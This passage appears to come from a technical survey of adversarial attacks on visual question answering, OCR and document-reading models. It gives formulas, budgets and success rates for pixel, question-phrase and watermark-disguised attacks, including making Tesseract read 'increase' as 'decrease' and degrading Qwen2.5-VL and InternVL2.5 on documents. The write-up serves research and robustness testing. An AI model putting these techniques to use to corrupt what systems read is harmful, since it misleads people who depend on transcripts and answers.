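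The loss has no term for attention, so these shifts were a by-product of forcing the answer. They may not have caused the wrong answers, because the attack also changes the image features the models use at every location. Xu and colleagues illustrate the shifts with only three photographs.

Even with a correct map, the model could still have answered wrongly. Xu and colleagues also attacked DenseCap, a model that marks regions of a photograph and captions each one, trying to change the captions without changing the regions. In one picture, DenseCap still located the plates but described them as "a window on a building".

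### Answers that no photograph could produce

Whether the attack worked depended mostly on the question and the target answer, and hardly at all on the photograph. Xu and colleagues combined ten question-answer pairs with 5,000 photographs. The attack succeeded on every photograph for nine of the pairs and failed on every photograph for the tenth.

The attack failed on a different pair for each model. MCB never answered "playing wii" when asked why a girl stood in a room holding something in both hands, and N2NMN never answered "japan" to "Who manufactured this plane?" One of the nine successes for each model was easy, because the target answer to "Is it raining?" was "no", which both models would probably have given for most photographs without an attack.

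Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to a language prior, a model's tendency to favour answers that often go with a question in its training data. They tested this by choosing target answers of the wrong type, such as a colour for a "how many" question. The attack's success rate fell to 7.8% on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. In another failed attempt, the target answer to "What animal is next to the man?" was "partly". The attack left MCB with no clear answer, and "yes" led with a probability of only 4.2%, just ahead of "middle" and "on wall".

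They also asked both models "What sport is this?" about 5,000 unaltered photographs. An attack on a single photograph could make a model give any of the answers it had given to these. N2NMN had given fewer distinct answers than MCB, so the attacker had fewer to choose from.

The likely reason is that the question also contributes to the answer's score, and an attacker who changes only pixels cannot alter the question. If training has made an answer improbable enough for that question, no pixel change within the budget can raise its score enough. This limits which mistakes an attacker can cause, but it is a poor defence. An attacker who wants to deceive someone would choose a believable wrong answer, and attacks aiming for such answers succeeded every time in the test with 100 photographs.

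The counts are also strict. When the target was "to left" and the model answered "left", Xu and colleagues recorded a failure.

### When the attacker does not know the question

An image altered for one question may still yield correct answers to others. In *QAVA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this on InstructBLIP, a vision-language model that writes free-form answers, using 32 photographs with 50 questions each. An answer received full credit if at least three of ten annotators had given it, and partial credit if one or two had. Without an attack, the average score was 78.0 out of 100. Attacks aimed at a single question per photograph lowered the score over all 50 questions to 57.1, and attacks aimed at all 50 lowered it to 42.4.

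QAVA, their query-agnostic attack, does not use the questions that people will later ask. It targets the Q-Former, a small network between InstructBLIP's image encoder and its language model. The Q-Former reads the question and condenses 257 image vectors into 32, which the language model receives along with the question. Let $q$ be these 32 vectors for the original photograph and $q'$ the same vectors for the altered one. The attack maximises the mean squared difference

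$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(q_{ij}-q'_{ij})^2,$$

where $M$ is 32, the number of vectors, and $N$ is 768, the length of each. It adds up this difference over several questions drawn at random from a VQA dataset, most of which have nothing to do with the photograph. Zhang and colleagues used 20 PGD steps with a budget of 8/255.

| What the attack changes | Questions used in the attack | Score over the 50 test questions |
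|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 78.0 |
| the final answer | one test question | 57.1 |
| the final answer | 25 random questions | 54.5 |
| the final answer | all 50 test questions | 42.4 |
| the Q-Former's output | one random question | 45.7 |
| the Q-Former's output | ten random questions | 44.9 |
| the Q-Former's output | all 50 test questions | 44.4 |

With ten random questions, QAVA did nearly as much damage as an attack that targeted the final answers and used all 50 test questions. QAVA took 387 seconds instead of 7,788 and used a fifth of the memory, because it doesn't run the language model.

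A single random question worked almost as well as ten, although Zhang and colleagues present the use of many questions as a strength. The advantage must therefore come mainly from attacking the Q-Former. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why unrelated questions work. Plausibly, the attack damages image information that the model needs for almost any question, much as Mei and colleagues' attack on the image encoder did without any text. The altered images also reduced the CIDEr score of InstructBLIP's captions from 160.5 to 16.9.

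They repeated the test on 8,000 questions from VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and asked about. The score fell from 33.08 to 10.69 with an attack that used ten random questions, and to 10.48 with an attack on the final answer that used the actual question. These two attacks also target different parts of the model, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of knowing the question. The table above gives clearer evidence that knowing the question adds little. When both attacks targeted the Q-Former, knowing all 50 questions lowered the score by only 0.4 points more than using ten random ones.

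After the attack, scores on VizWiz were highest for yes-or-no questions, at 59.0, compared with 9.5 for open-ended questions. A model can get many yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so a score of 59.0 may reflect little remaining ability to use the photograph.

QAVA transferred well to closely related models. Images computed on one version of BLIP-2, which also has a Q-Former, reduced InstructBLIP's score to 44.9, as much as images computed on InstructBLIP itself. The attack transferred less well to LLaVA, which uses a different image encoder and has no Q-Former. LLaVA's score fell from 78.3 to between 63.9 and 68.8, even after Zhang and colleagues added two techniques to improve transfer. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim model's design should therefore expect a much weaker effect than in the main results.

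### Changing the image and the question together

*VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker has no access to the VQA model but can download models pretrained on images and captions. Developers often build VQA systems by training such a model further on questions and answers. The attacker knows the question and its correct answers, and can change both the image and the wording of the question.

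A pretrained model has not learned to answer questions, so it offers no answer whose probability the attacker could lower. But many have learned to fill in hidden words, and VQAttack uses this ability:

1. Add a little random noise to the photograph.
2. Change the pixels so that the surrogate's internal vectors, in every layer of its image encoder and of the encoder that combines image and text, point away from their original directions.
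3. Have ChatGPT combine the question with a correct answer into a statement, and hide the answer. "What room is this?" and "kitchen" might become "This room is a ___".
4. Change the pixels again to make the surrogate less likely to fill the blank with the hidden answer.
5. In some rounds, also replace words in the question. BERT proposes the candidates, and the surrogate's gradient determines which to try first. A sentence encoder rejects replacements that change the meaning too much.
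6. Return to step 2 with the altered photograph and question, for a fixed number of rounds.

The attack performs the fifth step less often because questions are short, averaging just over six words in the VQAv2 dataset. For example, with three informative words and 40 rounds, it would edit the question every tenth round.

Yin and colleagues tested five models: ViLT, TCL, ALBEF, and a base and a large version of VLMO. They used 6,000 VQAv2 questions that all five had answered correctly, and counted an attack as successful if the new answer was not among the accepted answers. The table gives the success rates. Where surrogate and victim have the same name, the attacker had the pretrained model the victim was built from.

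| Surrogate | ViLT | TCL | ALBEF | VLMO-base | VLMO-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 79.0% | 28.0% | 30.4% | 25.7% | 26.0% |
| TCL | 21.8% | 76.5% | 58.4% | 47.5% | 30.5% |
| ALBEF | 21.6% | 61.3% | 75.2% | 42.3% | 26.0% |
| VLMO-base | 18.7% | 43.6% | 48.1% | 75.0% | 30.8% |
| VLMO-large | 13.1% | 33.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% | 61.6% |

Success was much higher when the attacker knew which pretrained model the victim came from. Without that knowledge, it ranged from 13.1% to 61.3% and was highest between TCL and ALBEF. ViLT was the hardest victim for every other surrogate and was also a poor surrogate, which Yin and colleagues attribute to its different structure and pretraining. For VLMO-large, the published VQAv2 figures with ViLT and ALBEF as surrogates are identical for six of the seven attacks compared. This looks like a copying error, so at least one of these results may be wrong.

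In tests between different models, BERT-Attack, which changed only the question, succeeded on 5.0% to 12.2% of the VQAv2 questions, while the best attack that changed only the image reached 38.3%. Most of VQAttack's effect therefore probably comes from changing the image. As with other word-substitution attacks, the edited questions may not keep their original meaning, since only a sentence encoder checked it. Someone who publishes a doctored photograph also normally can't edit the questions other people ask about it.

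### Empty phrases and extra questions

Some attacks add words to the question without changing the image. In 2018, Mudrakarta and colleagues used attribution, which estimates how much each word contributed to a model's answer, to find words that would mislead the model. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, adapted the idea to the conversational questions in VizWiz.

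Halbe's attribution method compares the full question with an empty one and divides the change in the model's output among the words. Words with little content, such as "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how", consistently received high attributions. Halbe combined them by hand into phrases that a person might naturally say, such as "in not many words". When he put that phrase before "what is the color of this fruit?", the model answered "1", apparently because it treated "many" as a sign of a counting question.

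The same phrase can go in front of any question, so these phrases are the textual counterpart of a universal perturbation. Pythia, which won the 2018 VizWiz challenge, scored 53% on the original questions. Adding "in not many words" before each question lowered its score to 42.3%, and adding "in not many words what is the answer to" lowered it to 38.2%.

The longer phrase lowered Pythia's accuracy by 15 percentage points. Pythia scored 35.4% when the question was empty, so this loss was about five sixths of the accuracy that the question had added. Many VizWiz questions have no answer, often because the photograph is unsuitable, so a model can score well above zero by labelling every question unanswerable. Pythia gave that label to 58% of the original questions and 97% of those with the longer phrase. A system that refuses nearly every question is useless to a blind user, although a refusal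 is less dangerous than a confident false answer.

Huang, Alfadly and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Robustness of Visual Question Answering*, appended whole questions instead of phrases. They represented each question as a vector of 4,800 numbers and looked for a few existing questions whose weighted sum came close to the user's question:

$$\min_{w}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|Aw-b\|_2^2 + \lambda\|w\|_1.$$

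The vector $b$ represents the user's question, each column of $A$ represents one of 186,027 candidate questions, and $w$ holds the candidates' weights. The second term pushes most weights towards zero, so only a few candidates have relatively large weights. For "How old is the car?" the top three were "How old is the truck?", "How old is this car?" and "How old is the vehicle?" "What is lifting the car?" ranked near the bottom of the top 21.

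Huang and colleagues appended three questions at a time and measured the accuracy of six models:

| Model | Question alone | With the three closest questions | With questions ranked 19 to 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM Q+I | 58.0% | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| MUTAN without attention | 60.2% | 50.0% | 45.6% |
| MUTAN with attention | 66.0% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| MLB with attention | 65.8% | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| HieCoAtt with VGG19 | 60.5% | 54.6% | 48.9% |
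| HieCoAtt with ResNet200 | 61.8% | 55.2% | 49.5% |

Even close paraphrases reduced accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points. The least similar questions reduced it by only another 4 to 6 points. Part of the drop may come from the length and unusual form of the input, since the models were trained on single questions.

This method is a test of robustness to noise more than an attack, because it picks questions for their similarity to the original without checking which ones mislead the model. A person given four questions in a row might also wonder which one to answer, and Huang and colleagues expect less similar questions to mislead people. The wrong answers are therefore weaker evidence of a fault than Pythia's failure on "in not many words", a phrase that leaves the request unchanged.

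### Questions that people write to defeat a model

An unaltered question can also cause a model to answer incorrectly. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers to look at a photograph and write questions that a VQA model would get wrong. The model, MoViE+MCAN, which won the 2020 VQA challenge, answered each question immediately. Workers could stop once they found an error or after ten attempts.

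At least two other workers then had to confirm that the answer was wrong and that the photograph was necessary and sufficient to answer the question. This excluded questions such as "What is the capital of USA?" Ten further answers per question served as the reference. Of 75,669 questions, 28,522 passed the checks and became the AdVQA dataset. Workers took about five attempts and four minutes on average to find one.

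The questions are ordinary, such as "What brand is the tv?" or "How many cartoon drawings are present on the cat's tie?" Three other models answered the first with Sony or Samsung instead of LG, and the second with one or two instead of four.

| | Score on VQA v2 | Score on AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 91.2 |
| MoViE+MCAN, the copy that workers questioned | 73.6 | 10.3 |
| MoViE+MCAN, a second copy trained separately | 71.4 | 26.6 |
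| UNITER-large | 73.6 | 26.9 |
| VILLA-large | 72.3 | 25.8 |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.7 | 33.5 |
| BERT, which sees only the question | 39.5 | 26.9 |

The score of 10.3 is low by design, because the dataset contains only questions that this copy got wrong. Of the other models that used both the photograph and the question, all but M4C scored within two points of BERT, which was not given the photograph. People, however, agreed on the answers more often than they did on VQA v2. Always giving the most common answer for each question type would have scored 27.4, more than most of the models.

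AdVQA's questions test abilities that models lack. A pixel attack starts from a question that the model answers correctly and shows that a tiny change to the image can change the answer, whereas in AdVQA the photograph is unaltered and the model is wrong from the start. Counting questions make up 42% of its test set, compared with 12% in VQA v2, and text in the photograph was enough to answer about 15% of the validation questions. A model that learned to count and read would do better on AdVQA but might remain just as vulnerable to altered pixels.

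VILLA, which was trained on adversarial perturbations, scored about one point lower on AdVQA than UNITER, a comparable model without that training. This is a single comparison with a small difference, so it shows only that the training brought no visible benefit on this benchmark.

All these scores date from 2021 and do not show how the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 would perform. Sheng and colleagues found that reading text and counting were among the main weaknesses, and a newer model could score far higher just by improving at those two tasks. A high score would not show that the model is hard to defeat, because the workers chose their questions to exploit a model from 2020. Sheng and colleagues therefore proposed collecting new questions with each new leading model, so that people could search for the mistakes it still makes.

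## Making Tesseract misread printed text

An OCR system only transcribes the text on a page, so an attacker knows the correct output in advance and can choose which words to change. In visual question answering, the correct answer depends on the question, which the attacker may not know. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, made Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR system, read "hire" as "fire" and "glad" as "sad".

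Anyone looking at the image still sees "hire". Attacks on text classifiers change the words people read, so researchers argued over whether the new words meant the same. An attack on Tesseract changes the words only in the transcript, so the attacker can aim for the opposite meaning.

### From a page to character probabilities

Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract 4, which finds the regions of a page that contain text, cuts them into images of single lines and scales each line to a standard format. A neural network then recognises each line as a whole. Older versions of Tesseract cut the line into single characters and classified them one by one.

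The network first shrinks the line image to a third of its height and width. A recurrent layer runs down each column and condenses it into one vector. Three more recurrent layers run along the line, left to right, right to left, and left to right again. For every three pixels of width, the network outputs 111 probabilities, one for each possible character and, presumably, one for a blank. A line 600 pixels wide therefore yields 200 sets of probabilities, called frames, far more than the line has characters.

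### The CTC loss

The training data pairs line images with their text but doesn't record which frames belong to which letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) allows training without this information. An alignment assigns each frame a character or a blank, written here as a dash. CTC turns an alignment into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then dropping the blanks, so "caa-tt" becomes "cat". A double letter needs a blank between its two copies, or they would merge.

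Over three frames, five alignments collapse to "at": aat, att, a-t, -at and at-. CTC adds up their probabilities. If $A$ is the set of alignments that collapse to the text $t$, and $p(a_i \mid x)$ is the probability of the alignment's symbol at frame $i$ given the image $x$, then

$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_{a \in A} \prod_i p(a_i \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{CTC}} = -\log p(t \mid x).$$

Suppose the network gives these invented probabilities for an image of the word "at":

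| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| t | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The alignment a-t has probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.168. The alignments aat and att have 0.126 each, -at has 0.063 and at- has 0.036. The total for "at" is 0.519, which gives a loss of 0.66.

An attacker might want the output "a", which starts with a total probability of 0.141 and a loss of 1.96. Fading the "t" slightly might change the probabilities in the third frame to 0.1 for "a", 0.1 for "t" and 0.8 for the blank. The total for "a" then rises to 0.447, while the total for "at" falls to 0.213.

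Choosing the most probable symbol in each frame can miss the most probable text, because several less probable alignments may give the same text and together have a higher probability than the most probable alignment. Tesseract therefore uses beam search, which keeps several promising alignments as it moves along the line and adds up the probabilities of those that give the same text.

Song and Shmatikov used the weighted form of the attack from the introduction, but replaced the classifier's loss with the CTC loss of the target text. For single words, they fixed the weight $c$ at 20 instead of searching for the best value for each image, and ran 1,000 steps. They computed the changes to the images on their own copy of the network, loaded with Tesseract's published weights, then tested the altered images on Tesseract itself.

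### Why pasted letters fail

Song and Shmatikov say that an attacker can't compute a set of adversarial letters once and paste them anywhere, because Tesseract's recurrent layers make the features at each position depend on the surrounding text. For example, a perturbation that turns the "in" of "include" into "ex" may have no effect on the "in" of "internally". Whole adversarial words also depend on the surrounding text, so the attacker must compute them again for each document.

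They give no success rates for pasted letters, but *FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) showed directly that neighbouring pixels can change how a network recognises a letter. The attack targeted Calamari-OCR, another line recogniser that uses CTC, and changed only an area about ten pixels to the right of the letter to be replaced. It still succeeded on 83% of words in Courier, a thin font, and on 36% to 45% in four other fonts. It needed about 18 times as much distortion as an attack on the letter itself, so the neighbouring pixels have much less influence than the letter's own.

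This influence also seems to be local. In *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2018) attacked a CTC recogniser on strings of handwritten digits. When they inserted, replaced or deleted one digit, only the alignment around that digit changed. The alignment usually settled within 100 steps, and the remaining steps shrank the perturbation. Partway through, the perturbation looked like the new digit, but by the end a person could no longer recognise the digit in it.

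### Words that look alike and mean the opposite

A small change is enough only if the target word looks like the original. Song and Shmatikov took pairs of antonyms from WordNet and kept those at most two single-letter edits apart for words of up to five letters, three for words of six to nine letters and four for longer words. Both words also had to be the same part of speech, so that the swap would not introduce a grammatical error. The 120 resulting pairs include "ascend" and "descend", "overtly" and "covertly", and "presence" and "absence".

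Replacing a word with its antonym can produce a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense. "They carelessly fired the barn" becomes "They carelessly hired the barn", because "hire" is the antonym of "fire" only when "fire" means to dismiss someone. A sentence can also make sense on its own but clash with the text around it, as when "I am glad that" becomes "I am sad that" in a cheerful letter. The semantic filter is meant to discard such swaps. Song and Shmatikov suggest using a language model to reject improbable sentences and crowd workers to judge whole documents, but they report no test of either.

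### Single words and whole emails

They rendered the 120 words in 16 font styles and tried to make Tesseract output the antonym. The success rates were:

| Font | Regular | Bold | Italic | Bold italic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arial | 94.2% | 96.7% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| Courier | 79.2% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Georgia | 91.7% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Times New Roman | 88.3% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% |

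The average is about 93%. Tesseract read at least 96.7% of the unaltered words correctly in every style, so the errors came from the attack. The average $L_2$ distortion was around 3. If this is on Tesseract's pixel scale of −1 to 1, it equals the distortion from turning two or three white pixels black, although the attack spreads the change over many pixels.

Song and Shmatikov also attacked whole documents, using clean images they rendered of emails from a public collection of Hillary Clinton's correspondence. In one email, a dinner invitation, they made Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21", "5 minutes" as "50 minutes" and the signature "Terry" as "Jerry". They changed the weekday and the date together because a mismatch could reveal the attack.

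In another email, a NATO statement welcomed President Obama's decision to "substantially increase" US forces in Afghanistan. Tesseract's transcript reads "substantially decrease", and further down, the US "decreases its commitment". In the next clause, however, the allies are still expected to "also make a substantial increase", which doesn't fit with a US decrease. A reader in a hurry could miss the inconsistency, but someone who noticed the "also" might check the original.

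Of the 7,945 emails, 2,207 (28%) contain a word from the antonym list that an attacker could try to swap. The attack could succeed on fewer emails than that, because many of the swaps might fail the semantic filter. Song and Shmatikov report no success rate for whole emails.

### When a classifier uses the transcript

If a program processes the transcript and nobody reads it, the text no longer has to make sense. Song and Shmatikov relied on this to attack sentiment and topic classifiers. For each word in a text, they looked for the replacement within two letter edits that most reduced the classifier's score for the correct label. They made the most damaging replacements first and stopped when the classifier mislabeled the text. They then altered the image so that Tesseract would output the new text.

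One review called a film "a whole lot of fun" with "one of the world's best actors". Tesseract transcribed these phrases as "a whole lot of junk" and "one too the worst best actors". The classifier's positive score fell from 0.91 to 0.07, although the review in the image still praised the film.

They made images for 250 short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and 250 long ones from IMDB. Tesseract's output matched the intended text in 92% of cases for the short reviews and 88.7% for the long ones, and the classifiers' accuracy fell from 100% to 5% and zero, respectively. A transcript with a few wrong characters could still mislead the classifier. The perfect starting accuracy and the near-total failure are both partly due to the choice of reviews, because they used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly and whose altered versions had already fooled it as plain text. The experiment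 therefore measures how well the text attack still works after the text is turned into an image and read by Tesseract.

The attack had to replace an average of 30% of the words in the short reviews to push the score for the correct label below 0.1, whereas changing 1% to 2% of an IMDB review was enough to push it below 0.01. When the task was to sort newsgroup posts into four topics, Tesseract output the text the attacker intended 84.8% of the time, and the classifier assigned 86.3% of the texts to the topic the attacker had chosen.

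An attacker could also corrupt a classifier's training data in this way. Song and Shmatikov replaced part of the Rotten Tomatoes classifier's training set with adversarial texts and retrained it, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell. But they retrained it on the texts they wanted Tesseract to output, rather than on its actual output, and used a separate sample of 300 images to check that Tesseract would produce such texts. The attack changed 87% of the words in this sample, so anyone who compared a few transcripts with the images would notice.

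The Rotten Tomatoes and newsgroup classifiers used only which words occurred, not their order. A current language model might flag "the worst best actors" as unnatural, but it would have no basis for flagging a fluent sentence in which "increase" had become "decrease".

### What the attack could not do

The attack requires full access to the OCR system, including its preprocessing and weights, and to any classifier that processes the transcript. Anyone can get this access for Tesseract, but a closed service would not provide it.

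The adversarial images also failed on other OCR systems, including GOCR and the old, character-based Tesseract, which both cut lines into characters. OCRopus has a recurrent network much like Tesseract's, but it was unaffected because it first turns every pixel fully black or white. This step turns faint grey marks on white paper plain white, which removes nearly all of the perturbation.

The third obstacle was printing, because a perturbation must be strong to survive a printer and a scanner, but Tesseract returns nothing for images that it rates as too noisy. Song and Shmatikov computed perturbations designed to withstand rescaling, printed them on A4 paper and scanned them. They show one success, the word "superiority", which Tesseract read as "inferiority". Its distortion was 14.3, about five times that of the digital version, and the word was visibly noisy. Tesseract rejected more images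 as the distortion grew, but the amount of distortion was not the only factor, since it also rejected an altered image of "implicitly" with a distortion of only 2.34, below the average for successful attacks.

### Hiding the change in a watermark

White paper makes even small perturbations easy to see. Grey specks that would disappear in a photograph look like dirt on a printed page. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, therefore confined the change to a shape that readers expect to see on documents and usually ignore. Let $f$ be the network, $x'$ the altered image, $t'$ the target text, and $\Omega$ a mask that is 1 inside the watermark and 0 elsewhere. The attack solves

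$$\min_{x'} L_{\text{CTC}}(f(x'), t') \quad \text{with} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; (1-\Omega)\odot(x'-x) = 0.$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel, so the second condition allows changes only inside the mark. The budget $\epsilon$ was 0.2 of the brightness range, or 51 of 255 steps, far larger than the usual budgets for photographs.

Chen and Xu attacked an open-source recogniser for Chinese that chooses among 5,989 characters. They took 158 sentences from the newspaper *People's Daily* and tried to make the recogniser misread one character in each as a similar-looking character of opposite meaning. They compared an ordinary attack on the whole image with several versions of the watermark. They then ran the images through Tesseract, whose weights they had not used to create the attacks. "Any error" includes the targeted successes.

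| Attack | Chosen text | Any error | Chosen text, Tesseract | Any error, Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 92.4% | 93.7% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Inside the watermark only | 60.8% | 61.4% | 19.0% | 88.0% |
| Inside the watermark, darkening only | 52.5% | 53.2% | 19.6% | 88.6% |
| Starting from a complete grey watermark | 55.1% | 71.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Around the edges of the characters | 87.3% | 88.0% | 19.6% | 83.5% |
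| Plain watermark, no attack | – | 37.9% | – | 17.1% |

Confining the change to a watermark lowered the success rate by about a third, which Chen and Xu attribute partly to always placing the mark in the centre of the line. The edge version, which looks like a printing defect, did almost as well as the unrestricted attack. Much of the damage done by the complete grey watermark did not come from the attack, since a plain grey watermark already caused errors in 37.9% of sentences.

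In the targeted attacks on Tesseract, four quite different perturbations all produced the chosen text in 30 or 31 of the 158 sentences. This looks like transfer, but the counts are suspiciously similar. Some of the character pairs may be so alike that almost any disturbance turns one into the other. Chen and Xu don't report how Tesseract read the sentences without a watermark, so we can't tell from the table whether this is the explanation.

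Heavy JPEG compression cut the unrestricted attack's targeted success rate from 92.4% to 38.6%, but the watermark attack's only from 60.8% to 46.2%. In two demonstrations, Chen and Xu made Tesseract read the driving licence number NHL12506717 as NAL12505717 and misread the revenue figures in a company's annual report, errors that no grammar check or language model could have caught.

FAWA, the follow-up attack on Calamari-OCR, places the watermark better. It first runs an ordinary attack, then puts the watermark over the largest area that attack changed. FAWA made Calamari-OCR output the chosen letter or word every time. Chen and colleagues also report 60% less perturbation than without a watermark, but this figure can hardly include the watermark itself. Its grey differs from white by about 81 of 255 steps, which would add far more distortion than they list.

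FAWA can also colour the mark to keep the black print readable. OCR systems convert colour to grey with a fixed formula, $0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$, where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the red, green and blue values. The attacker sets red to 255 and blue to 0 and solves for green. A grey of 174, for example, becomes an orange with a green value of 166. A person sees black letters on orange, while the recogniser receives the same grey as before. With such marks, the recogniser read "funniest" in a film review as "scariest".

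Neither study asked people whether the marks looked natural or whether they noticed anything wrong, so the claim that readers would ignore the marks is based only on the researchers' impression. Chen and colleagues also used the true text as the target, which produced watermarks that left Calamari's accuracy at 100%. Plain watermarks had lowered it to 6.6% for Courier and to between 53% and 77% for the other fonts.

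### Signs and labels in photographs

Scene text is lettering in photographs, such as the words on street signs and shop fronts. Its backgrounds are busier than white paper, so they hide perturbations better. Yuan and colleagues attacked CRNN, the CTC recogniser from the introduction, on three standard collections of cropped word images. With full access to the weights, they tried to make CRNN output a common word of the same length as the original, such as "BUSINESS" for "IMPORTED", and succeeded on at least 99.96% of the images in each collection.

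Their main contribution was speed. The usual attack reruns the optimisation with different weights on the loss and the distortion. They let the optimiser adjust the balance along with the image, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{u}\,\|x-x'\|_2^2 + \log u + \frac{1}{v}\big(L_{\text{CTC}}(x',t') + 1\big) + T\log v,$$

where $T$ is the number of frames and the optimiser also chooses the positive numbers $u$ and $v$. A larger $u$ makes the distortion count for less, and a larger $v$ does the same for the CTC loss. The logarithms penalise this, so the optimiser can't simply drop a goal. On one collection the attack took 480 steps, compared with 1,532 for a search over three weights. The faster attack left more distortion, 2.15 instead of 1.64.

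Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, extended such attacks to recognisers that use attention instead of CTC. They attacked two of these and three CTC models. The attention models output one character at a time, each depending on the previous ones, much as captioning models output words, so the attacker can use the log-probability of the whole target string, as Show-and-Fool did. One attention model read "ford" as "more" and "veer" as "ieee". The untargeted examples are less impressive because any difference counts as a success, including "youu" for "you" and "openn" for "open". Xu and colleagues also report that their images caused errors in Baidu's commercial OCR service.

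### Results that belong to the older design

All these attacks target networks that recognise one line or one word at a time. Newer document models such as Donut, Nougat and DeepSeek-OCR take in a whole page and generate its text, a change that Sun and colleagues trace. The success rates on Tesseract, Calamari and the Chinese recogniser therefore apply to the older design, as do the failed transfers and Tesseract's rejection of noisy lines. So do the findings about alignments, because a model that generates its transcript token by token has no CTC alignment to shift. The attention-based scene-text models are closer to the newer systems in this respect, although they output single words.

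A generative model also uses its knowledge of which words usually follow each other. This might help it restore a damaged word or lead it to a fluent but wrong one, and experiments on line recognisers can't show which is more likely. Disguising the perturbation as a watermark doesn't depend on CTC, and later studies have tried it on vision-language models. Transcription errors also harm programs that process the transcript, whether or not the recogniser uses CTC, because a classifier that receives "decrease" can't check the page, where the printed word is "increase".

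## Attacks on models that read whole documents

Models that read a whole page either answer questions about it, such as the total on an invoice, or convert it into structured text with headings, tables and formulas. Attackers with access to the weights have made some of these models fail on nearly every question about a page. An attacker who saw only the output text of a generative OCR model had far less success.

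### From plain watermarks to optimised ones

Software must often read business documents that carry a visible watermark such as "confidential". In *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put plain watermarks on 100 images of text, charts and tables and gave four vision-language models multiple-choice questions about them. InternVL2.5 lost up to 36% of its accuracy, but Qwen2.5-VL lost at most 7%. Marks scattered over five places usually did more harm than a single mark, and the word "MARK" did more harm than a plain rectangle.

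Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, let an attacker tune the pixels of such a watermark. The watermark attacks of 2020 had used this disguise to make OCR systems output chosen words. The new attack, WASP, tries to spoil the model's view of the whole page. It repeats the word "confidential" diagonally across the page at 30% opacity, so that the strokes cover about 8% of the area. It then changes the brightness of pixels inside the strokes and nowhere else:

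$$x_a = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x_w + M \odot \delta), \qquad |\delta| \le 0.5.$$

Here $x_w$ is the page with the plain watermark, $M$ is a mask that is 1 on the strokes and 0 elsewhere, and the clipping keeps every pixel value in the valid range. The limit of 0.5 allows changes of up to 127 of the 255 brightness steps, far more than the usual limits for photographs. Typical changes within the strokes were smaller, about 31 steps in attacks on Qwen2.5-VL and 51 in attacks on InternVL2.5.

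### Pushing the image tokens away from their clean values

WASP changes the image tokens (the vectors that the encoder produces for small patches of the page) as much as it can. It needs the weights of the image encoder and of the connector that passes the tokens to the language model, but it doesn't use the language model itself or any questions or answers.

For each token, the attack compares the direction of the vector on the clean page, $z_i^c$, with its direction on the attacked page, $z_i^a$. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The basic loss averages the positive cosines over all $N$ tokens, and the attacker minimises it:

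$$\ell_i = \max(0, \cos(z_i^c, z_i^a)), \qquad L_{\text{hinge}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i.$$

Once a token is at right angles to its clean value, its term is zero and the attack works on the other tokens. The idea comes from Mei and colleagues' attack on CLIP's patch vectors. They preferred the cosine to the squared distance because an attack could increase the distance by changing a few dimensions that the next layer largely ignores.

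An average can hide a small region that the attack has barely touched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a page has 100 tokens. Ninety belong to the background and have a cosine of 0.1, while the ten that cover the invoice total still have a cosine of 0.9. The average is only 0.18, although the model can probably still read the total. Han and colleagues therefore sort the tokens into $R$ groups, compute the average $s_r$ for each group, and combine the groups with a formula that stays close to the largest value:

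$$L_{\text{BAL}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} e^{\beta s_r}\Big).$$

With $\beta = 10$, the value they used, the loss in the example is 0.83. The ten tokens of the invoice total now get nearly all the weight, up from a tenth in the plain average.

For Qwen2.5-VL, the groups are the text blocks, tables and other regions that a separate layout detector finds on the clean page. InternVL2.5 cuts a page into square tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole page, and each of these images is a group. Grouping raised the success rate from 87.6% to 96.8% on Qwen2.5-VL but only from 69.7% to 71.9% on InternVL2.5. Han and colleagues suggest that a tile often mixes several text blocks with background, so averaging within it can still hide a readable region.

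### Results on two document readers

Han and colleagues tested the attack on 5,349 DocVQA questions about 1,285 document pages and on 1,592 TextVQA questions about photographs that contain text. They counted an attack as successful when the model answered correctly on the clean image but gave a wrong answer, an irrelevant answer or no answer on the attacked image. They used a language model to judge the answers.

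| Input | DocVQA, Qwen2.5-VL | DocVQA, InternVL2.5 | TextVQA, Qwen2.5-VL | TextVQA, InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
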